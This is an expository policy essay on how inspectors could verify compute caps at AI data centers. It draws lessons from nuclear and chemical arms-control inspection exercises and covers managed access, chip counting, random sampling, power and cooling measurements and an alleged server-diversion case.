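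The inspectors had to guard against a host that might swap its own seals, so they added glitter in glue to each one and photographed the random pattern it produced. Later they flicked between old and new photographs to look for changes. They also used an information barrier, a device that showed only a green or red light, to check whether a closed container held the declared material.

Many of the problems were mundane. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams had thought the December visit settled most questions, but in June they still had to negotiate many details before work could proceed.

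The shrouds caused a more serious problem because inspectors could not seal the ones covering tools that Torland needed for the dismantling. A host could use an unsealed shroud to hide a radioactive source that would produce false detector readings, or a shielded container for removing material. Britain and Norway left this problem unsolved. It would also arise in a data hall whenever a host covered equipment that its staff still had to reach.

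Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what the two governments called obvious weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. None of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The published account includes no attempt by Torland to cheat, so the exercise did not test whether the inspectors' confidence was justified. The two governments suggested developing a way to measure confidence.

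### A less helpful host

The same partnership wrote a harsher scenario for its next exercise, in December 2010. Britain now played Torland, in a low-security building at one of its Atomic Weapons Establishment sites. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had been OPCW inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first, behave as though they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering anything. The two governments published the results in *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*.

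Luvania and Torland negotiated on the first day. Luvania asked for building plans, a GPS reading, transport details and information about how the weapon containers were made. Torland refused every request. It also limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing the rules for handling explosives and radioactive material. Torland also wanted small, short visits because they are easier to control. Inspectors cannot easily tell how far safety motivates such limits.

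The visits on the second day went badly because of an unplanned dispute over what "the facility" meant. The inspectors thought it meant the room that held the container, while the hosts thought it meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing. As a result, changing used up a significant part of the 75 minutes. A facility agreement that defined the word could have prevented the dispute.

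The two sides had also agreed on a way to trust seals that Torland supplied. The inspectors picked two sets at random, kept one for destructive testing and were supposed to keep the other in sight until Torland's staff used it. At some points both sides lost sight of the seals despite the extra escorts, who found the sealing work hard to manage.

Luvania's inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They had no plans of the building and could not explore it, so they could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material. The planners concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and raises confidence. That is plausible, but the two exercises also differed in their teams, building and task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the host's attitude. The 2010 run does show that inspectors can receive the promised access and still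 be unsure of what they have seen.

### Allies who could share secrets

The United States and Britain could make their exercises more realistic because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information. If a protective measure failed, any secrets revealed would reach only people entitled to know them. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* describes four managed access exercises between 2002 and 2011.

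At the first rehearsal, in Britain's Burghfield weapons plant, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust during the negotiations, though the teams later reached compromises. The plant carefully prepared selected staff to talk to the visitors, and these staff revealed nothing sensitive. In 2006 Pantex took the opposite approach and gave its staff scripted answers to prevent leaks. Pantex was an honest host, but the scripts made the visitors wonder whether the people reciting them really worked there. The visitors' confidence recovered as they received more information.

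*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the largest exercise, held in 2010 and 2011. The United States played the fictional country Tachonia, which sent inspectors to watch Avalonia, played by Britain, dismantle a warhead. The teams spent 18 months negotiating and preparing. In November 2011 they followed a realistic mock warhead, with real fissile material and simulated explosives, through an operational building at Burghfield. They surrounded the work with a "room within a room", a boundary of cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors, to give the inspectors confidence that nobody had removed or swapped nuclear material.

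Trust suffered in a dispute over authentication, the inspectors' checks that an instrument works properly and that nobody has tampered with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of the dispute. The inspectors did not expect to explain why they ran particular tests or why they accepted or rejected a piece of equipment. The host expected an equal say, partly because a mishandled test could make a compliant country fail verification. The inspectors found the host's requests for reasons intrusive and controlling. When they rebuffed these requests, the host began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

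Even with better manners, the two sides would have had conflicting needs. The host must confirm that an instrument is safe and will not record secrets (certification), while the inspectors must be sure that the host has not altered it. If either side is left alone with the instrument, the other has a reason to distrust it. A team that wanted to attach its own monitoring device to a host's AI cluster would have to agree with the host beforehand on how each side will check the device, including who may open it and who must explain a rejection.

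### Chemical plants and a desert

In British trials under the chemical treaty, inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, and felt that it was leading them. John Walker of the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office presented lessons from these trials at the workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited. He advised hosts to be open wherever they had no particular security concern, and never to give an incomplete or wrong answer when they could find the right one. He also reported that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully. Some AI companies may think that their data halls are an exception, and a rehearsal would be a good way to test this.

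Rehearsals for the treaty banning nuclear tests have been much larger. In November 2014, the CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the treaty, began a simulated inspection in Jordan involving two fictitious countries. It lasted five weeks and used 150 tons of equipment (Mackby 2015, *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*). The head of the evaluation team saw clear improvements over a 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan and three smaller ones held in the two years before Jordan (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*). The 1967 inspectors also improved with practice. One group averaged 26 minutes per weapon for its first batch and 16 for its second.

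### What a paper study would have missed

Field Test 34 directly compared field inspections with desk work. After the inspections, five teams of three from the AEC's laboratories judged the same types of weapon from a booklet containing the information available at each level of access. From the lowest level to the highest, they were right 58, 64, 66 and 79 percent of the time, compared with 48, 68, 75 and 80 percent in the field. For testing whether a given set of data can distinguish a real weapon from a fake, a paper study gives similar results at much lower cost.

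But the booklet drew on data from the field test, and it could not have reproduced the technician's careless remark or the faulty scales. Torland also would not have learned from a paper study how many escorts it needed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports a similar view from the leader of the inspection team in NuDiVe, a later dismantlement exercise at a German radiation laboratory, who said that the exercise's lessons could not be replicated behind a desk. Planners of an AI exercise could therefore decide on paper which records would reveal a training run, and use their time on site to find out whether people can obtain those records under the agreed limits.

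The exercises are a weaker guide to how rivals would behave. Americans inspected American plants in 1967, and the later British exercises paired NATO allies. The visitors had no reason to spy, so the hosts had little to fear from them. Britain and Norway built a "mutual will to succeed" into their scenario, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification*. In the 2022 NuDiVe exercise, the host team assumed that earlier visits had created some trust, according to the exercise report published by the University of Hamburg. The UK-Norway teams also grew friendlier during the week, though their governments noted that this happens in real inspections too.

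Scripted hostility, as in 2010, can show how a suspicious host slows an inspection, but testing whether inspectors would catch a cheat requires someone to actually cheat. The 1967 planners did arrange for cheating, but they described their laboratory tricks as relatively unsophisticated. Most of the uranium deceptions overstated the content by about 2 percent, and specialists thought a host could get away with about 5 percent. The inspectors' 4 percent detection rate in the host's laboratories may therefore be higher than it would be against a determined rival. If an AI company invited friendly researchers to inspect its data center and nobody tried to deceive them, they might well report high confidence, as Luvania's inspectors did in 2009, without learning whether they could detect a violation.

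## What would inspectors see in a data hall, and how could a host cover it?

Data center operators already treat ordinary visitors much as Torland treated its inspectors. Microsoft requires visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get management's approval in advance. An escort stays with them throughout, and their badges don't open any doors. Everyone who enters the data center floor may carry only approved devices and goes through full-body metal screening on the way in and out. Amazon's cloud business has similar rules. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, each permission covers a named layer of the building and expires at a set time. Unlike a host under managed access, though, an operator that refuses to show a visitor something doesn't have to offer other proof instead.

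A 2024 press tour gives an idea of how much an outsider can learn under such limits. Elon Musk's company xAI let a technology site film inside Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in Memphis. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* warns that some images are blurred and some details deliberately vague. Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* adds that a non-disclosure agreement covered the power draw and the size of the pumps. The article still reports that each rack held 64 accelerators and that the racks stood in groups of eight, which implies about 1,563 racks in the cluster. However, the server maker Supermicro sponsored the tour, and the video showed only its part of the site. Inspectors who saw only what the host had chosen could not check such a total.

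### From the gate to the operations center

No operator or government has published a route for inspectors through an AI data center. The table shows an illustrative route through the imaginary site with 70,000 accelerators, based on operators' current practice and the covers that the chemical treaty allows.

| Stop | What inspectors can see, hear or measure | Secrets at risk | Claim it helps to check | Protection |
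|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Guards, cameras, vehicles, entry logs | Security routine | Count, if hardware is leaving | Fixed route; no personal devices |
| Loading dock | Crates, shipping labels, serial numbers | Suppliers, custom chips, pace of expansion | Count | Covered labels; packaging put away |
| Data hall | Racks, cables, pipes, heat, fan noise | Rack layout, custom chips, cooling design, tenant names | Count and connections | Shrouds; marked path; host-held camera |
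| Network room | Switches, ports, labeled fiber | Network design, bottlenecks, tenant names | Connections | Numbered tags over labels |
| Power and cooling plant | Chillers, pumps, generators, meters | Cooling design, spare capacity | Count, roughly | Covered nameplates; agreed meters only |
| Operations center | Dashboards, alarms, camera feeds | Job names, tenants, gaps in security | Type of work | Blanked screens; one agreed display |

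At the gate, the host's own security could help make up for the chemical treaty's ban on searching people. Microsoft already screens everyone who leaves the data center floor, and inspectors who watched the screening might notice an employee carrying out an accelerator. The inspectors would have to watch in person because the guards work for the host.

At the loading dock, inspectors could pick a crate and ask for its record. AWS, for example, scans new equipment and tracks its owner, location and status. The host should cover labels and put away empty packaging, because a tray molded for a custom accelerator reveals the chip's dimensions. Empty containers revealed similar information in Field Test 34.

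Shrouds in a data hall must let air through, or the servers behind them will overheat. A rigid screen standing a little away from each rack would hide the equipment and still let inspectors count racks. Inspectors could also name a rack and a past date, and the host could play back surveillance video to show whether anyone had moved servers in or out. Microsoft, for example, points cameras at the front and back of every rack and keeps surveillance recordings for at least 90 days. The video would not show what the servers computed, and a dishonest host could edit it.

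Cable labels in the network room can reveal the name of a customer or project. At Colossus, ServeTheHome saw that workers had labeled each fiber. If the host covers such labels with numbered tags, inspectors can still follow a cable from one end to the other.

A rival can learn much about the power and cooling plant without a visit. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at xAI's next site, Colossus 2, and estimated that they could cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, or roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite pictures, convert them to power, and divide by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 70,000 accelerators, that range runs from 50,000 to 98,000 even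 if the analysts know the chip type, so they could not tell whether the site holds 70,000 or 90,000. Meters inside the plant could narrow the range. The host reveals less by showing the plant than by showing the data hall, although xAI did keep its power draw secret.

The operations center is the most sensitive stop, but inspectors may learn little there. Staff at Google's control stations monitor the building and its power and handle repair tickets, so their screens may show nothing about the computing jobs. Microsoft forbids access to Microsoft 365 systems and customer data from inside its data centers, so the people who can see such work sit elsewhere. If the relevant records are in another city, the facility agreement must say where inspectors can read them. Otherwise a host could blank every screen in the operations center, then appear to cooperate by offering to unblank them, without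 revealing anything about the jobs.

Before the inspectors leave, the two sides must agree on which notes and photographs they can take with them. TweakTown reported that Musk's team reviewed the Colossus video and asked for parts of it to be blurred. In an inspection, a host that could blur images on its own could hide evidence. Instead, the host could take each picture the inspectors request, and both sides could review it before anyone leaves the building. They could lock disputed pictures in an on-site cabinet under both sides' seals.

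### What a host removes before the visit

Hosts also protect secrets by removing or wiping sensitive items before inspectors enter, which is called sanitization. Taking a network diagram off a wall does little harm, but wiping a drive could destroy the only record of a training run.

Some operators have systems that could destroy evidence automatically. In 2024, Google described how it encloses certain racks and fits them with tamper alarms. If someone opens the enclosure and then a server's case, the software may stop sensitive services, wipe data, disconnect the rack from the network, or move its work to other machines, possibly in another data center. An inspector who asked to see inside a server could cause the evidence to be erased even if both sides acted in good faith. The host would have to suspend the system for the chosen rack, but would be reluctant to do so because the system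 is meant to keep strangers from accessing a running machine.

A dishonest host could also destroy logs during routine storage disposal and claim to be protecting customers. Secure disposal is itself good practice. AWS, for example, keeps control of any storage device that has held customer data until it has securely decommissioned the device.

A facility agreement could require the host to cover items or lock them away instead of wiping them, since inspectors can later ask the host to remove a cover. It could also require the host to stop destroying drives and deleting logs as soon as it receives notice of an inspection, and to list whatever it moves. A host that wanted to cheat could still wipe a drive and leave it off the list, though shorter notice would give it less time to do so.

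Running jobs can also keep inspectors from opening a server. ServeTheHome could not open one at Colossus because the machines were busy training. If the host pauses a job to let inspectors look inside, it loses computing time, and the accelerators may lose the contents of their memory. Inspectors should therefore take any readings they need from a running machine before asking to open it.

### A covered row that belongs to someone else

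Suppose the inspectors at the imaginary site come to a row of 16 shrouded racks. The host says that a bank rents the row for ordinary servers and that the contract forbids visitors. Even if this is true, the inspectors still need to know what is in the row, because a tenant's accelerators count as much as the host's under a compute cap. They have little need for the tenant's name.

The least intrusive check is a power reading. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 recent Nvidia accelerators at over 100 kilowatts and a typical non-AI rack at about 10. If the host is honest, the row of 16 racks should draw around 160 kilowatts. Sixteen AI racks, holding 1,152 accelerators, would draw more than 1,600. One AI rack running at full power among 15 ordinary ones would raise the total to about 250. The inspectors must measure every supply to the row, because a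 server may have several power supplies. ServeTheHome counted four on each server at Colossus. Given the rigged laboratories of 1967, the inspectors should also insist on a meter that both sides have checked.

A power reading cannot detect accelerators that are switched off. To help inspectors check for these, the host could lift the bottom half meter of each shroud while they look along the row from the doorway. Racks as dense as Nvidia's need pipes for liquid coolant, while ordinary servers usually need only fans. If inspectors saw no pipes, the row would be unlikely to contain dense AI racks, but it could still contain older accelerators, some of which are air-cooled. Weighing the racks is less practical because staff would have to disconnect a customer's rack and roll it onto a scale, and a heavy rack might just be full of disks. Scales would be more useful at the loading dock.

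If doubt remains, the inspectors could choose four of the 16 racks at random for the host to uncover, with the tenant's name taped over. If eight racks held idle accelerators, the inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one did, they would have a 25 percent chance. That one rack would hold 72 accelerators, about 0.1 percent of the declared total, and the two governments might well tolerate the risk. The host would need to change its contracts with tenants to permit this check before any inspection.

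### Access that reassures also exposes

Inspectors learn something about the bank from each of these checks. The power reading shows how busy its servers are, and the random pick shows what equipment it buys. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that side effects of this kind are the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that their state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

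Their model puts this in terms of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the watched state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapses, G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, a 10 percent chance of success requires a detection rate of at least 33 percent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required rate rises to 88 percent, so faster cheating requires much more intrusive inspection.

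The side effects set an upper limit on openness. If detecting cheating at the required rate takes more openness than that, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, this limit would not exist, and Coe and Vaynman show that some agreement would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The model assumes that successful cheating becomes visible at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its leverage. A state that had secretly trained a stronger AI model might prefer to keep it secret. Inspectors would then need an even higher detection rate than the formula gives.

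In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, an agency that hid weapons programs and also guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow the regime. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Inspectors at a data center could make the same mistake about a shrouded rack. This is a good reason to judge a host by the alternatives it offers rather than by how much it covers.

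Negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them at its own plants. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The power reading on the covered row works on the same principle.

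AI data centers are a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria because permitted and forbidden work look alike, and the most valuable secrets are on the machines that inspectors want to check. A commercial site in a country with a free press would be easier than a military one, since rivals already know more about it and it holds fewer state secrets. A hall where a company's customers and an intelligence agency share the same racks would be harder still.

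### Daley's three warnings

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this history to a possible US-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs. Its first warning, taken from Coe and Vaynman, is that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. A monitor checking that a run stayed under a threshold might also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work.

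The second warning is that better analysis makes harmless-looking data more revealing. Summary reports could show over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is. Inspectors could combine even a narrow answer with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications, which might point to the date of the next model. The host must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data that inspectors store today.

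Outside analysts have already shown that part of this is realistic. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s and names four likely types of chip, without anyone going inside. But nobody has shown that an analyst could reconstruct a laboratory's schedule from inspection data, so that part of Daley's claim is still a plausible fear.

The third warning, which draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is about politics. Instruments have measurable error rates, but governments decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, though neither figure came from seismology. Opponents of an agreement can treat any remaining gap as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable, and the single idle rack in the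 bank's row would be such a gap.

Daley's main point is that these problems reinforce each other. A host that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic critics use the doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle on both sides.

The most direct way to protect a host's secrets is to design checks that reveal less. Harack and colleagues point out that the trade-off between verification and secrecy may vanish if a check discloses nothing beyond compliance, and does vanish if the other side already knows whatever the check would disclose. They expect workable compromises for most of the AI agreements they studied. In a data center, this favors yes-or-no answers over exact readings, and checks on the cooling plant, which satellites can already see, over checks on the racks. An impartial third party could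 also inspect and report only whether the host complied. Coe and Vaynman caution that this fails if a rival's spies infiltrate the third party, as the CIA reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

Some states accept the danger anyway. Vaynman argues in a later book on arms control that political upheaval at home can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A change of leadership may therefore allow an agreement that the trade-off had blocked.

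Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and technical staff should test how much information leaks when someone repeats a measurement or combines it with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a hostile state. No rule can stop an intelligence agency from combining an inspection result with its own sources.

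A mock inspection could measure how much secret information leaks. The organizers would give the team's notes, approved photographs and meter readings to separate analysts, who would try to work out the host's secrets using current AI tools and public satellite pictures. Analysts did a similar search by hand after Field Test 34, but analysts with today's tools might also find secrets the host hadn't thought to put on its list.

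## How could inspectors count chips without opening every server?

Before inspectors can count accelerators, the two sides must agree on what counts as one. Gaming cards and some ordinary processors can also run AI models, though less efficiently, and a storeroom may hold boards that no longer work.

### What counts as one accelerator

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI computation, plus other hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it. It acknowledges that there is no bright line and leaves a more precise definition to an annex. It therefore bases its monitoring rule on combined capacity, requiring any group of chips that are in one place or share a fast network to be at a declared site if their total capacity exceeds 16 "H100-equivalents".

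One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. To compare it with other models, the draft uses total processing performance (TPP), a score that also appears in US export controls:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,824. Chips can usually perform twice as many steps a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by b keeps the score about the same for both lengths.

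If a newer accelerator scored 40,000, it would count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and 70,000 of these accelerators would count as 177,000 H100-equivalents. A host could therefore more than double its capacity without changing the number of accelerators, so inspectors must check the model as well as the count. With this unit, it also doesn't matter whether a package that joins two pieces of silicon is treated as one accelerator or two.

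Under the draft, broken, defective and surplus chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. Otherwise a host could claim that working boards were broken and leave them off the list. The rule is a small burden for an honest host. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the imaginary site with 70,000 accelerators would add about 315 failed ones to its storeroom each year.

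Inspectors also need to count chips as of a set date, because new machines keep arriving. Under the draft treaty, each state updates its register of chips at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. For a single inspection, the host could freeze its list when it is notified of the inspection and record later deliveries separately.

### Racks, trays, serial numbers and software

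The quickest method is to count racks and multiply by the declared number of accelerators in each. The host needs to show only the outside of the racks. The total will be wrong if some racks are half empty or hold a different model.

Inspectors can check more closely by opening a rack's door and counting the trays, which are servers that slide in like drawers. If each tray holds four accelerators, a full rack of 72 has 18 trays. From the front, a tray of accelerators may look much like a tray of disks, so inspectors would want to pull a few out. The host would have to stop the work running on those trays, so it makes sense to pull only a sample.

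Serial numbers let inspectors compare individual machines with the host's inventory and the manufacturer's sales records. They can also reveal that a host has shown the same machine at two sites. But a serial number on a sticker is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary.

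The host's management software can list every accelerator in minutes. This list is the most complete source but also the least trustworthy, because the host can easily delete 20 racks from it, just as the plant staff changed a laboratory reading in 1967. Inspectors should treat the list as part of the declaration and check it against machines they choose themselves.

### The dummy servers

US export enforcement gives the best evidence of how physical chip checks can go wrong. In the March 2026 indictment mentioned earlier, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went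 on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the conspirators allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025.

The US Commerce Department then planned its own check. Prosecutors say that one defendant and a broker prepared by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the check to December 2025 and reports that the conspirators also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases to show that the buyer had enough data center space. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not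 guilty.

If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading stickers in that warehouse would have shown only that the right labels were there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check the company representatives' credentials against those the company sent in advance. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

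A stronger check, called attestation, uses a secret key that manufacturers build into some recent accelerators. The inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and they check the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica cannot produce a valid signature, and neither can a real chip that is switched off. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a state with physical access. A host could also pass the number over a network to a real chip elsewhere, so the inspectors would need to disconnect the rack from the network first or time the reply.

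The smugglers allegedly had to make it look as if missing accelerators were still there, but a host above its compute cap would have to hide accelerators that were present. The easiest way might be to put a storage server's label on a tray of accelerators.

### How many racks to check

Inspectors do not have to open every rack to make such tricks risky. If they choose racks at random, their chance of finding at least one false rack is

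P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where

- N is the number of racks in the declared set;
- d is the number of racks whose contents differ from the declaration;
- n is the number of racks the inspectors check;
- C(a, b) is the number of different ways to choose b items from a items.

C(N, n) is the number of samples the inspectors could draw, and C(N − d, n) is the number that contain no false racks. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing all the false racks, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one.

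This example rounds the imaginary site up to 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators each. The table shows how many racks inspectors must check for a 95 percent chance of success.

| False racks | Accelerators in them | Racks to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 950 |
| 5 | 360 | 450 |
| 10 | 720 | 258 |
| 20 | 1,440 | 138 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 57 |

If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per rack, checking 138 racks would take 23 hours and checking 950 would take 158 hours. The longer check would take nearly twice as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an entire challenge inspection.

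The agreement's purpose should decide which row applies. At the speeds assumed earlier for the imaginary site, 20 false racks would need about five and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the draft treaty prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 20 false racks could reach in 20 days and a single one in about 13 months. Even one false rack therefore matters under that treaty, and sampling alone is a poor way to find it.

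Larger sites need only slightly more checks. At a site with 10,000 racks, of which the same 2 percent are false, inspectors need to check about 148, ten more than at the smaller site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) uses a simpler formula that allows inspectors to draw the same item twice. For 20 false racks among 1,000, it gives 149 checks instead of 138, which is close enough for planning, but for one false rack among 1,000 it gives almost 3,000, about three times the number of racks.

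These figures hold only if inspectors recognize a false rack whenever they check one. If they recognize it half the time, they need to check about twice as many racks. The host must also have no time to prepare the selected racks before inspectors check them. Inspectors could select a few racks at a time and watch them from the announcement of the selection until the check is finished.

Some hosts would object to handing over a full list of serial numbers, which might reveal their suppliers and how fast they are expanding. In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for nuclear declarations that could help. In a data center, the host would turn each rack's entry, together with a secret random number, into a short code and hand over only the codes. When the inspectors picked a rack, the host would reveal its entry and random number, and the inspectors would recompute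 the code to check that it matched. The host could not change an entry after the draw, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the racks they did not pick.

### Accelerators that are not on the list

Random sampling tests only the set that inspectors draw from. If the host keeps 50 racks in a room that is missing from the floor plan, inspectors could check all 1,000 declared racks and find nothing wrong.

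Baker describes two inspections that detect opposite kinds of cheating. In one, inspectors pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, which exposes a host whose chips have gone elsewhere. In the other, they count the chips in the server rooms and check whether selected ones are on the list, which exposes a host with more chips than it listed. Enforcing a compute cap requires finding extra chips, so inspectors should sample chips from every rack in the building, including those the host has declared as storage or as belonging to a tenant.

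Baker suggests looking for secret rooms by adapting design information verification, a nuclear inspection practice in which inspectors compare a building with its declared plans. Inspectors could use cameras and satellites to watch for later construction. During a visit, they would guard the exits of rooms they had not yet checked, in case staff tried to move machines out. A host might claim that it had just shipped out a chip the inspectors had picked, so Baker proposes requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

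These methods don't find accelerators in another building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and has no noticeable external cooling. They estimate that even if analysts traced most of the AI chips whose owners are still unclear, about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for.

### Power, heat and purchase records

Running accelerators use electricity, so a power meter might reveal machines that a host has left off the list. But the count depends on how much power each accelerator is assumed to draw. Scher and Thiergart, citing Nvidia's data sheet for its DGX H100 server, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, including their share of the server's power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same data sheet but round to about 1 kilowatt. If a site's racks draw 91 megawatts, that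 would mean 70,000 accelerators at 1.3 kilowatts each, or 91,000 at 1 kilowatt. In the dispute over the imaginary site, rounding alone could make an honest host appear to be hiding accelerators.

The conversion from power to computing capacity is less accurate when a site mixes chip generations. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a chip two years newer does about 2.6 times as much work with the same electricity. Suppose the imaginary site draws 91 megawatts and holds only H100s. If the host replaced a quarter of them, measured by power, with chips two years newer, the meter reading would stay the same but capacity would rise from 70,000 to about 97,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart add that power accounting is difficult where AI and ordinary servers share a building.

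Idle or switched-off accelerators also make a site look smaller than it is. An honest site that is quiet at night might draw 60 megawatts and appear to hold only 46,000 accelerators. A dishonest host with 90,000 could switch off 20,000 before the inspectors arrived, and the remaining 70,000 would draw the expected 91 megawatts.

A high reading is therefore more informative than a low one. If an H100 can account for at most 1.3 kilowatts and nothing else is on the same circuits, racks that draw 117 megawatts must hold at least 90,000 H100s. A reading of 91 megawatts rules out very little, because the host may have switched some machines off. Wasil and colleagues also expect coarse energy measurements to detect only large violations. Meters that run between visits would help because they would record the highest draw, so the host would have to leave its extra machines off the whole time to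 hide them.

Cooling offers a check on the meter. Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, and for water cooling

heat in kilowatts ≈ 4.2 × flow in liters per second × temperature rise in °C.

A rack that draws 100 kilowatts and warms its cooling water by 10 degrees Celsius needs about 2.4 liters of water a second, so inspectors can check the power meter against the water's flow and temperature. If the water carries away much more heat than the metered power would produce, there may be a hidden power supply. Inspectors still have to estimate the number of accelerators from the power, so measuring the cooling doesn't correct the errors caused by mixed or idle chips.

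Purchase records avoid the conversion problem. Inspectors can take the number of accelerators at the last count, add deliveries, subtract removals, and compare the result with what they find. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a state's books with its material. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald would trace a random sample of them through invoices, shipping documents, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and many small resellers handle the chips. US export filings also record what a company has shipped over time, not what is on a site today.

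Records are most useful when the host does not control them. A chipmaker in a third country could tell inspectors how many accelerators it had sold to the site's owner. If the host state's own companies made the chips, the state might be able to alter both the chipmaker's records and the owner's. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors verify the locations and owners of random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, starting at the factory. Scher and Thiergart consider this practical for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Millions of existing chips are harder to trace because nobody tracked them centrally when they were sold.

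### Keeping the count valid between visits

A chip count starts to go out of date when inspectors leave. To account for this, Scher and Thiergart's low-technology scheme for locating AI chips would have each country report its AI data centers, count the chips in them and keep a register up to date. Inspectors would visit to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips was present. If a host might move chips between visits, inspectors would add the cameras and joint monitoring of entrances and exits described earlier. Countries could also move their chips into fewer buildings without changing who owns them.

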